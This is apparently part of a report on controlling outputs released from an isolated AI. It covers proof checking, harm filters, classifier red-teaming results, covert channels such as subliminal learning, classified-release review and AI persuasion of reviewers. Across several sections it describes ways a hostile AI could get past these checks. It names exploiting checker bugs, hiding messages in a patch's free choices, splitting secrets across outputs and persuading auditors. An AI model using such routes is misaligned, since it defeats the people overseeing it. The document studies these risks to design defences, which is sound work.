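Finally, the checker may have a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found during 2026 in Lean's kernel, the small component that checks every proof, and in other proof checkers, after AI became good at finding them. Breitner had not seen an AI try to exploit such a bug without being asked to. The operators of an isolated AI can't rely on this, since the AI could search for a bug that gets a false statement accepted.

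Running several checkers helps, and Lean users now have 36 to choose from. If their bugs were independent and each accepted one false proof in 1,000, two together would accept one in a million. An AI that knows both programs could look for a bug they share, so the real protection may be much weaker. Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement. That proof assumes the standard rules of set theory, and the computer still has to run the program correctly.

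### Can any procedure detect every harmful program?

No procedure can decide correctly, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove this from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. The argument has four steps:

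1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm always gives the right answer.
2. Take any program T and build a new program that first runs T in isolation, then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if T stops, since otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
4. Harm could therefore decide whether T stops, whatever T is. Turing proved that impossible, so Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program, with the state of the world as its input. They conclude that nobody can compute whether it is safe to let such a machine act. They accept that approximate methods may still work, with an error rate that can be very small but never zero.

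*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the University of Cambridge research center CSER, objects that engineers need to understand particular programs, not arbitrary ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Developers could also design an AI not to run arbitrary programs.

Some programs can still be very hard to analyze. In an earlier version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) noted that nobody had proved whether about 40 tiny programs, each with five internal states, ever stop. An online collaboration settled these cases in 2024 with a proof checked by Coq, a program similar to Lean.

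Release reviewers have an easier task than the one in the theorem, which requires the right answer about every program. Reviewers only need to avoid accepting a harmful one, and they can do that by refusing any output that comes without a valid proof. If the AI submits a program too convoluted for anyone to understand, they can reject it without working out what it does.

Under this rule, reviewers will always reject some harmless programs, no matter how much AI improves. Suppose every harmless program had a proof that the checker would accept. Someone could then run T in isolation while searching through all possible proofs that the program built from it is harmless. Either T would stop or the search would succeed. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so some harmless programs must have no proof that the checker would accept.

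Engineers probably rarely want these programs. A more common loss would come from good patches that the AI can't prove safe in the time available. Suppose a fix is worth $10,000 today and $1,000 less for each day of delay. Writing the specification takes one day and costs $1,500, and the AI can prove 60% of its good patches. The average value is 0.6 × $9,000 − $1,500 = $3,900. If the company reuses the specification for the next patch and loses no time, the average rises to $6,000.

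Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that formal verification can contain a superintelligence, because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. Isolation makes this less of a problem, since reviewers have to verify only the output, not the AI. A payment program, for example, has a limited set of inputs that its owners can describe in advance. The objection is stronger when the output is itself a general-purpose AI, or a plan whose success depends on how millions of people react.

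*On Controllability of AI* accepts that a tic-tac-toe program can be fully verified, but argues that partial safety isn't enough for systems that could threaten humanity. Refusing unproved outputs gives only partial safety, because it protects against harms that somebody has specified. An operator facing a very capable AI would have to worry about harms that nobody has specified.

### Where programs for proof-backed AI stand

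The UK has made one of the largest public investments in this approach. ARIA, the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, launched Safeguarded AI to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI systems. ARIA wanted guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aircraft. It also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

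The program has since changed direction. In May 2026, its director, Nora Ammann, wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA had moved £18 million from training specialized AI to building tools for specifications and proofs, because general-purpose AI was improving faster than ARIA had expected. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program has £59 million in funding and now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and invited teams to verify security-critical components or try to break them. The program is due to end in 2027.

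For isolated AI, the tools may therefore arrive without any rule requiring developers to use them. Ammann's team wants specifications that can limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, which would cover much more than whether a program crashes. It also plans to use certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, an AI might search for a mathematical function that always decreases as a power grid returns to normal after a disturbance. If a checker confirms this property, the grid is stable, at least in the model.

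Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving, so her team is also developing ways for people to write and audit them. That work may matter more for releasing outputs than faster proofs do, because the engineer's main problem is knowing what to ask for.

### Outputs that only the world can test

Many useful outputs have no proof to check. Suppose an isolated AI designs proteins to bind a target, such as a molecule on the surface of a virus, and one design in ten works. No checker could identify the working designs in advance with certainty, because nobody has a complete and exact model of how proteins behave.

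A laboratory would therefore have to receive the designs before anyone knew which were useful. If each design had an independent 10% chance of binding, the laboratory would need 29 of them for a 95% chance of at least one success. A protein of 100 amino acids, with 20 possibilities for each, takes about 432 bits to describe. Twenty-nine designs would total roughly 12,500 bits, close to the size of the forty-line patch.

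Operators could put the laboratory inside the isolated area and release only the designs that worked, although this would be expensive and would give the AI's outputs a path into the physical world. The test would also have the same weakness as a specification, since measuring only whether a protein binds its target wouldn't show whether the protein also binds something in a patient's heart.

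## How well do automatic filters tell harmful outputs from useful ones?

Automatic filters can block most outputs that look harmful and few that don't, but they can't detect harm that doesn't show in an output's visible meaning. They suit outputs that no proof can cover, such as a protein design or a page of advice, because operators can describe the harm with examples instead of defining it exactly. In return, operators must accept some errors of two kinds. The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that a filter passes, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags.

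### From word lists to classifiers

The simplest filter is a word list, which blocks any output that contains a forbidden term. It is fast, and anyone can see why it blocked something, but it ignores context. Programmers stop a running program with a command called "kill", so a list meant to catch violent text could block a useful software patch. It would also miss a line of code that lets a stranger log in without a password, because that line uses the same words as any other login code.

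A pattern check searches for secrets by their format. Most payment card numbers have 16 digits, and the last is a check digit that a program can calculate from the others. Testing the check digit rules out nine out of ten random 16-digit numbers. But if a report lists 5,000 transaction references of that length, the filter will flag about 500 of them as card numbers by chance. It would also miss a sentence about a customer's debts, which has no fixed format.

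A label check, like the one in the guard, works only if the label is correct, and an isolated AI shouldn't label its own work. Operators could give each output the label of the most secret data the AI has read. But once the AI had read one confidential payment record, all its later outputs would be labeled confidential, even a spelling correction to a public web page.

None of these filters takes an output's meaning into account, and neither do the guard's checks of a file's structure. A classifier, which is a model trained on examples of harmful and harmless text, does so to some extent. It scores each new output by how likely it is to be harmful, and operators block everything that scores above a threshold they choose. A classifier can detect dangerous instructions in words that nobody thought to list. It can also score an output incorrectly if it is unlike any of the training examples,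 and it often can't provide a reliable explanation for its score.

### How Anthropic tested its classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of classifiers on its Claude models, which answer the public over the internet and are not isolated. The classifiers are meant to stop users from getting help with weapons, so the tests measure resistance to hostile users rather than to a hostile AI.

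In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. It allowed explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and forbade help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example questions and answers for each category, and the team added translations, paraphrases and known attacks. They then trained one classifier to read users' questions and another to read the model's answers. The second classifier scores an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

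The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single strategy that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. They spent more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which had answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype was impractical because it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's public service.

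For a later version, the team set limits on false alarms, then chose the thresholds that blocked the most attacks within those limits. They tested it with automated attacks of kinds not used to train the classifiers. The protected model refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, with a larger increase for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7%.

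Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that some harmful answers look harmless without the question that prompted them. They replaced the two classifiers with one that reads both the question and the answer, which worked better but needed 50% more computing. To reduce this, they had a smaller classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. In the final version, the first screening is done by a probe, which is a simple calculation on a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while producing text). The probe needs almost no computing, and it sent about 5.5% of traffic on for further screening.

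| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The reduction in the computation that the filters add is large and well established. Anthropic puts the final system's addition at about 1% of what the model itself uses. The improvement in security is less certain, because the final system's rate of serious weaknesses is based on a single case in about 198,000 attempts. A serious weakness here is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. With one case, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.03 per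 thousand attempts, which is worse than the first system's result. Nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the final system, but expert testers outside the bounty program had found one for the version before it.

The table shows how many weaknesses testers found. It doesn't give a miss rate, which would require counting the harmful answers that got through in ordinary use. Counting those would take a better filter than the one being tested.

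An isolated AI would be easier to filter in some ways. A public chatbot has to start answering within seconds, so its filter checks each answer while the user is already receiving it. During the prototype test, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Operators of an isolated AI could avoid this by holding each output until every check has finished. They could also keep the filter's decisions from the AI, whereas attackers on a public service can see each refusal and try again.

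Filtering is harder, though, when the AI itself may be the attacker. A classifier trained to recognize weapons advice does not detect flaws in a software patch, and a probe depends on the activations of the model that the operators distrust.

### Ten harmful outputs in ten thousand

Suppose an isolated AI produces 10,000 outputs a day and 10 of them are harmful. A filter has a 5% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate. With N outputs, H of them harmful, a miss rate m and a false alarm rate f:

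outputs flagged = H × (1 − m) + (N − H) × f

harmful outputs released = H × m

The filter catches 9.5 harmful outputs a day on average and wrongly flags 99.9 harmless ones, so fewer than one in eleven flagged outputs is harmful. It also releases an average of one harmful output every two days.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The loose and strict settings below are invented, but the pattern is typical:

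| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Flagged per day | Harmful outputs released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 20% | 0.1% | 18 | 2 a day |
| Middle | 5% | 1% | 109 | 1 every 2 days |
| Strict | 1% | 10% | 1,009 | 1 every 10 days |

Moving the filter from the loose setting to the middle one stops 1.5 more harmful outputs a day and adds about 90 false alarms, or 60 for each harmful output stopped. Moving from middle to strict stops 0.4 more a day and adds about 900 false alarms, or roughly 2,250 for each. If a false alarm costs the company $10 in lost or delayed work, moving from middle to strict is worth it only if an average harmful output would do more than about $22,500 of damage. A login flaw on a live payment server could easily cause that much damage, but a badly worded summary probably wouldn't.

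These results also depend on how many outputs are harmful. If a hostile AI made 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs harmful, the middle setting would release 50 harmful outputs a day. The filter's miss rate would probably rise too, because testers measure it on a collection of examples and a hostile AI could produce outputs quite unlike them.

In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess the safety of each conversation just after responding. At a 1% false alarm rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If a system produced 10 harmful outputs a day, a filter that caught the same shares would release an average of 2.2 of them, or 0.6 if all ten were high priority.

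The comparison is with another classifier, so a harmful conversation that both overlooked would not count as a miss. The method takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation, and Zhang and colleagues report that it has exposed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. With an isolated AI, the method would rely on the suspected system to report on itself. Those reports might expose a dishonest user, but they would be weak evidence of whether the model itself is dishonest.

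### What happened when Fable 5 launched with strict filters?

Fable 5 shows how a strict threshold can make a model less useful. Anthropic launched it on June 9, 2026, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, although Anthropic chose to divert most requests about biology and chemistry.

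Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which meant deliberately blocking some requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

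Safeguards can lower a model's score sharply on some tests while barely changing its average. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports on independent tests from around the launch. The evaluation company Vals AI gave the model 75.14% on its overall index when the weaker model took over after refusals, and 74.92% when every refusal counted as a failure. On a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures cut the score from 93.18% to 55.56%. On a test of long tasks called Agents' Last Exam, the safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks. The model passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those where the weaker model took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so not all of that gap comes from the switch.

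If a laboratory isolates an AI because the AI works on viruses or software attacks, nearly all of the laboratory's requests would be on topics that these classifiers block. The laboratory would learn very little from a false alarm rate measured on public traffic, so it would have to measure the rate on a sample of its own outputs.

Anthropic has since reduced interventions. In August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a new classifier had cut biology-related switches by about 85%. The team had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* then announced about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests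 between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

Part of that improvement comes from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards blocked. For biology, Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate for either version. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% comes from a more accurate filter and how much from a more lenient one. Fable 5.1 still has a wide safety margin, and Anthropic says the model's safeguards are more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

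Some requests will stay hard to classify however good the filter is, because the same information can help a doctor or a poisoner. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and chemists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic addresses this by giving vetted professionals a version with fewer restrictions. The operators of an isolated AI may be better able to handle such requests, because they usually know who will receive each output.

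They could also copy the practice of switching to a weaker model. If a filter blocks the isolated AI's patch, a less capable model that the company trusts could write one instead, so a false alarm would mean the engineer loses only the difference in quality between the two patches.

### Filters judge only the visible meaning

Every filter described so far evaluates what an output would mean to a reader. A message hidden in the patch's free choices, such as the order of two independent lines, doesn't change that meaning. No version of the patch looks more dangerous than the others, so a classifier can't detect the message, whatever its threshold.

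This may matter even if the AI has no intention of hiding anything. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a preference to another through data that has no visible connection with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models:

1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats. They then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
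2. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student fifty different questions along the lines of "What is your favorite animal?", a hundred times each.

After training, the student often names the teacher's favorite animal much more than it did before. In one of Nief and colleagues' setups, where the favorite was the wolf, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The preference reached the student even though the filter in step 2 lets through no words at all, which is about as strict as a filter can be.

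The effect requires the student to start from the same base model as the teacher, meaning the same weights before either received its special training or instructions. Cloud's team did not find the effect when the base models differed. One proposed explanation is that a model's weights link unrelated words and numbers, so an instruction to love cats also slightly changes which numbers the model tends to produce. Training an identical model to produce those numbers would then make it favor cats through the same links. A model with different weights would link the numbers to other things.

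Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a training method that takes little compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of adjustments to add to them. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized set of adjustments, weak or absent with very small or large ones, and absent when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. When they tested the wolf student with a different system prompt, the share fell from 50.4% to 19.9%, and to 12.9% with none. The Llama 3.1 models didn't show the effect.

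Operators still can't rule out subliminal learning. Cloud's team found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through a commercial training service whose methods are not public. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats it as one of several forms of "covert influence". In another form, the training examples come from an existing collection, and the influence comes only from which ones somebody selects. A filter that checks each example separately could approve them all without detecting that influence.

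For an isolated AI, the danger is limited to outputs that people use to train other models, because people who only read the outputs don't pick up the model's traits. But a company might well want to release an isolated model's answers as training data for a smaller model outside, and the smaller model may come from the same base. If the isolated model has a harmful tendency that nobody has found, the smaller model could acquire it even if the company checks the answers for harmful content.

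### Rewriting and adding noise

Since a filter can't detect a hidden message, operators can try to destroy one without finding it. Babcock and colleagues suggested adding noise to an AI's intended outputs. A trusted program or person could also rewrite each output in different words. Both methods also damage the useful content, and how much they damage it depends on the type of output.

The payment report has forty rows, each containing a count of failures. If the AI could change each count by up to 5 in either direction without anyone noticing, it would have 11 choices per row, or about 3.5 bits. The whole report could then carry 138 bits, enough for a 128-bit encryption key. If the operators add a separate random whole number between −5 and 5 to each count, the capacity falls to about 0.9 bits per row, or 36 bits for the report, and the AI would need four reports to send the key.

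The added noise makes each count wrong by 2.7 failures on average. That hardly matters for a count of 400, but a true count of 6 could appear as anything from 1 to 11. The errors partly cancel when the engineer adds all forty rows together, so the total would typically be off by about 20. She could still see whether failures were rising overall, but she could no longer trust the counts for rare error codes, which may be the ones she is investigating. Health-data platforms face a similar tradeoff when they round small counts to protect patients.

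Adding noise to the patch would not work, because changing characters at random would break the program. The patch could be rewritten, but the rewriter can make mistakes. If it introduced an error in one line out of 200, a forty-line patch would have an 18% chance of containing at least one error. The company would have to test the new version from the beginning, and any proof about the original would no longer apply. Prose is simpler to rewrite, but a rewriter can easily change "this may cause the crash" to "this causes the crash".

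Rewriting may also leave the hidden information in place. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested this with Pythia-160M, a very small language model. The researchers replaced every number in the training data with a random one, keeping each number about as frequent as it had been in the biased teacher's replies. Across four preferences and three versions of the model, the new data still passed on 40% to 92% of the original effect. Much of the preference was therefore carried by how often each number appeared, which reshuffling would not change.

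Operators could add enough noise to change those frequencies too, but the payment report would then be less useful to the engineer, who wants to know how often each error occurred.

Using a student with a different base model avoids the problem without altering the data, at least for the kind of transfer that Cloud's team studied. Nief and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that removed the effect by leaving out of the training any tokens that the teacher and student would have predicted differently. A company that did this would lose much of the benefit of releasing the data, because a student learns most from those tokens.

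## How does classified-release review work, and would it work on an AI?

In classified-release review, authorized officials compare a document with written descriptions of the secrets it might contain. Operators of an isolated AI could use the same method on outputs that a filter can't judge, because a person can ask what an output is for and who will receive it. It would work best when the operators know which secrets they are protecting and the outputs are few enough to read. It would work poorly on new discoveries, on thousands of outputs a day, and on long texts that might persuade the reviewer to release them.

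### How a government decides what is secret

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for most classified information in the United States. It defines three levels by the harm to national security that officials could reasonably expect if the information got out: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe the damage, and the information must belong to one of eight categories, such as weapons systems or intelligence sources. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify must leave the information unclassified.

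Few people can make that first decision. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counts 1,661 officials with the authority to classify new information. Other staff with security clearances can only apply decisions that one of those officials has already made. If they write a report from two secret sources, they copy the sources' markings and use the later declassification date. They can also consult a classification guide, in which an authorized official has listed what to protect, at what level and for how long.

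Officials may classify a collection of individually harmless items if together they reveal a damaging connection that no single item does. The order calls this compilation. For example, a navy's fuel orders might show how far a ship can travel, and its mail schedule might show which ports the ship visits. Neither may matter alone, but someone with both might work out the ship's patrol route.

The order was still in force when the Oversight Office reported in August 2025. The National Security Council began overhauling the system in June 2022 but had produced no new policy by the end of 2024. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body created by Congress, still lists reform among its plans in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026).

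### How information gets out

Historical records are released mainly because of their age. A record of permanent historical value loses its classification at the end of the year in which it turns 25, even if nobody has reviewed it, so agencies have to look for exceptions before then. The order lists nine grounds for an exception, including that the record would identify a human source or help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

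Many records contain information from several agencies. An embassy's message might quote an intelligence report and describe a weapon, but the State Department can decide only whether to release its own part. The National Declassification Center refers the other parts to the agencies they came from, which have one year to decide. If an agency misses the deadline, its information in that record loses protection.

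People who receive access to secrets commonly sign an agreement to submit their books and articles for prepublication review, even after they leave the job. Reviewers tell the author what to remove. Courts have enforced these agreements strictly. In 1980, the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, give up his profits from a book about the fall of Saigon because he had published it without submitting it for review, although the government did not argue that the book contained any secrets.

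Exporting a file from a working classified network is more like releasing an output from an isolated AI, because somebody outside is waiting for it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) sets out this procedure for secret and top secret systems:

1. A "trustworthy source" reviews the data and authorizes the export. The chief information security officer decides who may do this.
2. The same source signs the data digitally, so that any later change is detectable.
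3. If someone will carry the data out by hand, staff validate the signature, search all the text for keywords and look for markings that don't suit the destination.
4. Data that fails a check goes into quarantine until someone has reviewed it.
5. A log records the transfer, ideally including who authorized it and why. Staff verify the whole log at least once a month.

The trustworthy source can be a "service" as well as a person, so software could authorize some exports. A company that copied this procedure would have to keep that software and the signing key out of its isolated AI's reach.

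### Costs, delays and mistakes

Official figures for the cost of secrecy are unreliable. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The Information Security Oversight Office could not tell whether the drop between 2021 and 2023 was real or came from changes in accounting. By its count, the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees work mainly on declassification, 58 of them on prepublication review.

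The State Department publishes clearer numbers for public requests for its records, only some of which involve classified papers. A request takes 190 days on average, according to the US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, a poster by Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024), reports that the department processed 12,576 requests in fiscal 2023 for $65.2 million, or about $5,200 each. It received 15,713 new requests that year, so the backlog grew by about 3,100.

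Release can take many years even when there is little to read. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, wrote a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence that presidents had received about al-Qaeda. A person could read it in half an hour, and the commission wanted its records released as fully as possible. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026) shows that the board was still pressing for the summary's release as the 25th anniversary of the attacks approached.

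Inspectors also find many errors. The Information Security Oversight Office examined 161 classified documents and found mistakes in 34% of them, though the most common mistake, a missing list of sources, doesn't mean the decision to classify was wrong. Eight of the nine classification guides that inspectors read were deficient in some way, and three gave no specific reasons for classifying or left too much of the decision to the reader. At one agency, none of the employees interviewed knew their guide existed.

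In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Lauren Harper calls overclassification "rampant" under both parties. The classification order tells officials to leave doubtful cases unclassified, but they probably have a stronger incentive to classify them, since a leaked secret can end a career and few people will notice a harmless page that stays classified. Reviewers of an AI's outputs would have a similar incentive to reject them unless their employer also counted the good outputs they rejected.

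### Training software on past decisions

The amount of material is growing much faster than the staff. Jeffery Charlston, who heads the State Department's review division, wrote in Perspectives on History (2023) that his reviewers could process at most eight million pages a year, or just over one terabyte. The Obama presidential library alone holds 250 terabytes of digital records. Reading it all at this rate would take about 200 years, though much of it won't need the department's review.

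In October 2022, the State Department began testing whether software could do part of the review. It started with diplomatic cables, the formal messages between Washington and its embassies, because they have a consistent layout. Data scientists trained a model on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996. The model scores each new cable from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning it looks more like the cables reviewers withheld. The software releases cables with very low scores and withholds those with very high ones, and people read the rest.

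The first test used more than 78,000 cables from 1997 that people had already reviewed. Government Executive (2023) reported that the model agreed with the human reviewers about 96% of the time. Charlston adds that the model was right in 99.29% of its decisions to release and 81.43% of its decisions to withhold. The department had made it overprotective because people would check whatever it withheld.

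The department then used the model on all 121,536 classified cables from 1998. Reviewers read a sample first, so that the data scientists could retrain the model on topics that were new that year and on what was still sensitive in 2023. The model then took 20 minutes to score the full set. People checked some of the results, the data scientists retrained it again, and people checked once more:

| | First pass | After retraining |
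|---|---|---|
| Confident enough to release | 60% | 91% |
| Confident enough to withhold | 1% | 1% |
| Unsure, left to people | 39% | 8% |
| Reviewers agreed with release | 99.9% of 1,587 checked | 99.5% of 2,037 checked |
| Reviewers agreed with withholding | 86.9% of 1,427 checked | 58.1% of 405 checked |

Stehle and colleagues traced the 58.1% figure to the reviewers rather than the software. The reviewers had misread the guidance on what to withhold, and the department corrected them. Overall, people had to decide on about 20% of the cables, and the department accepted the model's decisions on the rest.

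The 99.5% is less reassuring than it looks, because so few cables contain anything to protect. The department accepted the model's decision on about 97,000 cables. If reviewers would have withheld 0.5% of those, the model released about 490 that a person would have kept back. The department withheld 2% of all the cables, or about 2,400. On those figures, the model would have missed about 490 of the 2,890 cables that needed protection, or one in six. This estimate is rough because it rests on about ten disagreements in a sample, some of which may have been the reviewers' mistakes. Releasing a cable by mistake may also do little harm, because the cables are at least 25 years old. The same wouldn't be true of a login flaw in a patch that a company installs today.

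By June 2024, the software had reviewed 450,000 cables, and the department was trying it on other kinds of files. People still check samples and handle the uncertain cases. Developing it cost about $400,000, according to Federal News Network. Other agencies are following. The CIA showed the declassification board several tools in July 2025, and the research laboratory ARLIS has been testing models on real records for uses that include prepublication review. In November 2026, the Defense Department introduced a system to manage its growing volume of classified material (Federal News Network, *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling*, 2026).

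### Would the same review work on an AI?

This kind of review would work on some AI outputs. Suppose the engineer's company writes a guide that lists customer records, passwords and the layout of its network as secrets. A reviewer with that guide could check a forty-line patch in a few minutes, and might notice oddly chosen variable names that a filter would let through.

The reviewer would check only for secrets, though, so the company would still need someone who understands the code to look for harmful lines.

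A guide also can't list what nobody knows yet. If the AI discovers a weakness in a widely used cipher, no entry will cover it, and software trained on past decisions will have no similar case to learn from. Under the US order, an employee who produces new information that seems to need protection, but who lacks the authority to classify it, must protect it and send it to an agency with that authority and knowledge of the subject. The agency has 30 days to decide. This procedure depends on the employee recognizing the danger and reporting it, which operators can't expect of an AI they distrust. It is also slow. If an AI produced 10,000 outputs a day, 1% contained something new, and each decision took the full 30 days, 3,000 outputs would be waiting at any time.

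Reading that many outputs would be a problem even without discoveries. At ten minutes each, 10,000 outputs take 1,667 hours. If a reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, the company needs 278 reviewers to finish in a day, which is a fifth of the number of people who work mainly on declassification across the US government. Software that cut the work by 80%, as the State Department's did, would reduce the number to 56. But the company would first have to train the software on thousands of earlier decisions about similar outputs.

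The volume of outputs is even harder to handle because items that seem harmless separately can reveal something sensitive when combined, a problem known as compilation. One patch might reveal which software a payment server runs, another which staff can restart it, and a report might show when nobody is watching it. An attacker could use all three together. Ten thousand outputs make about 50 million pairs, far too many for people to compare, so reviewers would need software that searches everything already released. Classified cables pose the same problem in principle, but an AI could deliberately split information across several outputs to leak it.

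Human authors also have reasons to cooperate that an AI may lack. A reviewer can ask a former official where a paragraph came from, and the official knows that Snepp lost his book's earnings for publishing without review. Operators can question an AI too, but a dishonest one would write its answers to get its output approved. Operators can also shut the AI down or retrain it, but whether that would deter it depends on its goals.

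### Can an output persuade its reviewer?

Experiments show that AI can change people's minds in conversation better than human experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

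The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. Limiting length therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

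People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false, with a correlation of 0.05. In release review, a reviewer who isn't an expert might likewise not notice that the AI's reasons for approving a patch are wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

Waiting before deciding would probably not help a reviewer much. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Waiting a day would leave most of the effect in place, and after months most outputs would be worthless.

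Covert persuasion in everyday use seems much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a custom chatbot to use for ordinary tasks. For some of them, it argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. Votes on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with the covert chatbot, too little to distinguish from zero, and by about 21 points after the open conversation.

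One reason is that the subject never came up for 40% of the people the chatbot was supposed to influence. A release reviewer has to read every output, so an isolated AI would have a chance to influence the reviewer each time. But lack of exposure explains only part of the result. If the chatbot had no effect on the people who never saw an argument, it moved the others by about 0.057 standard deviations, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a code comment is therefore probably much less dangerous than a ten-page report on why the patch is urgent.

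A small average effect could still matter. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 1% of harmful outputs. If persuasion raised that rate by one percentage point, twice as many harmful outputs would get through. The participants in both experiments judged political proposals rather than code, and none was a trained reviewer with a guide and a reason to be suspicious. The effect on trained reviewers could be smaller, but operators should measure it on their own staff before relying on that.

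### Making reviewers harder to influence

The simplest precaution is to keep the AI from arguing for release. Operators could require a form with fixed fields for the patch, the fault it fixes, the files it changes and the tests it passed. Someone other than the AI would fill in the reason for releasing the patch. The reviewer could also read the code with its comments removed. This works well for a patch, which a computer can test. But a research report consists mostly of argument, and a reviewer who sees only its conclusions can't judge whether they are right.

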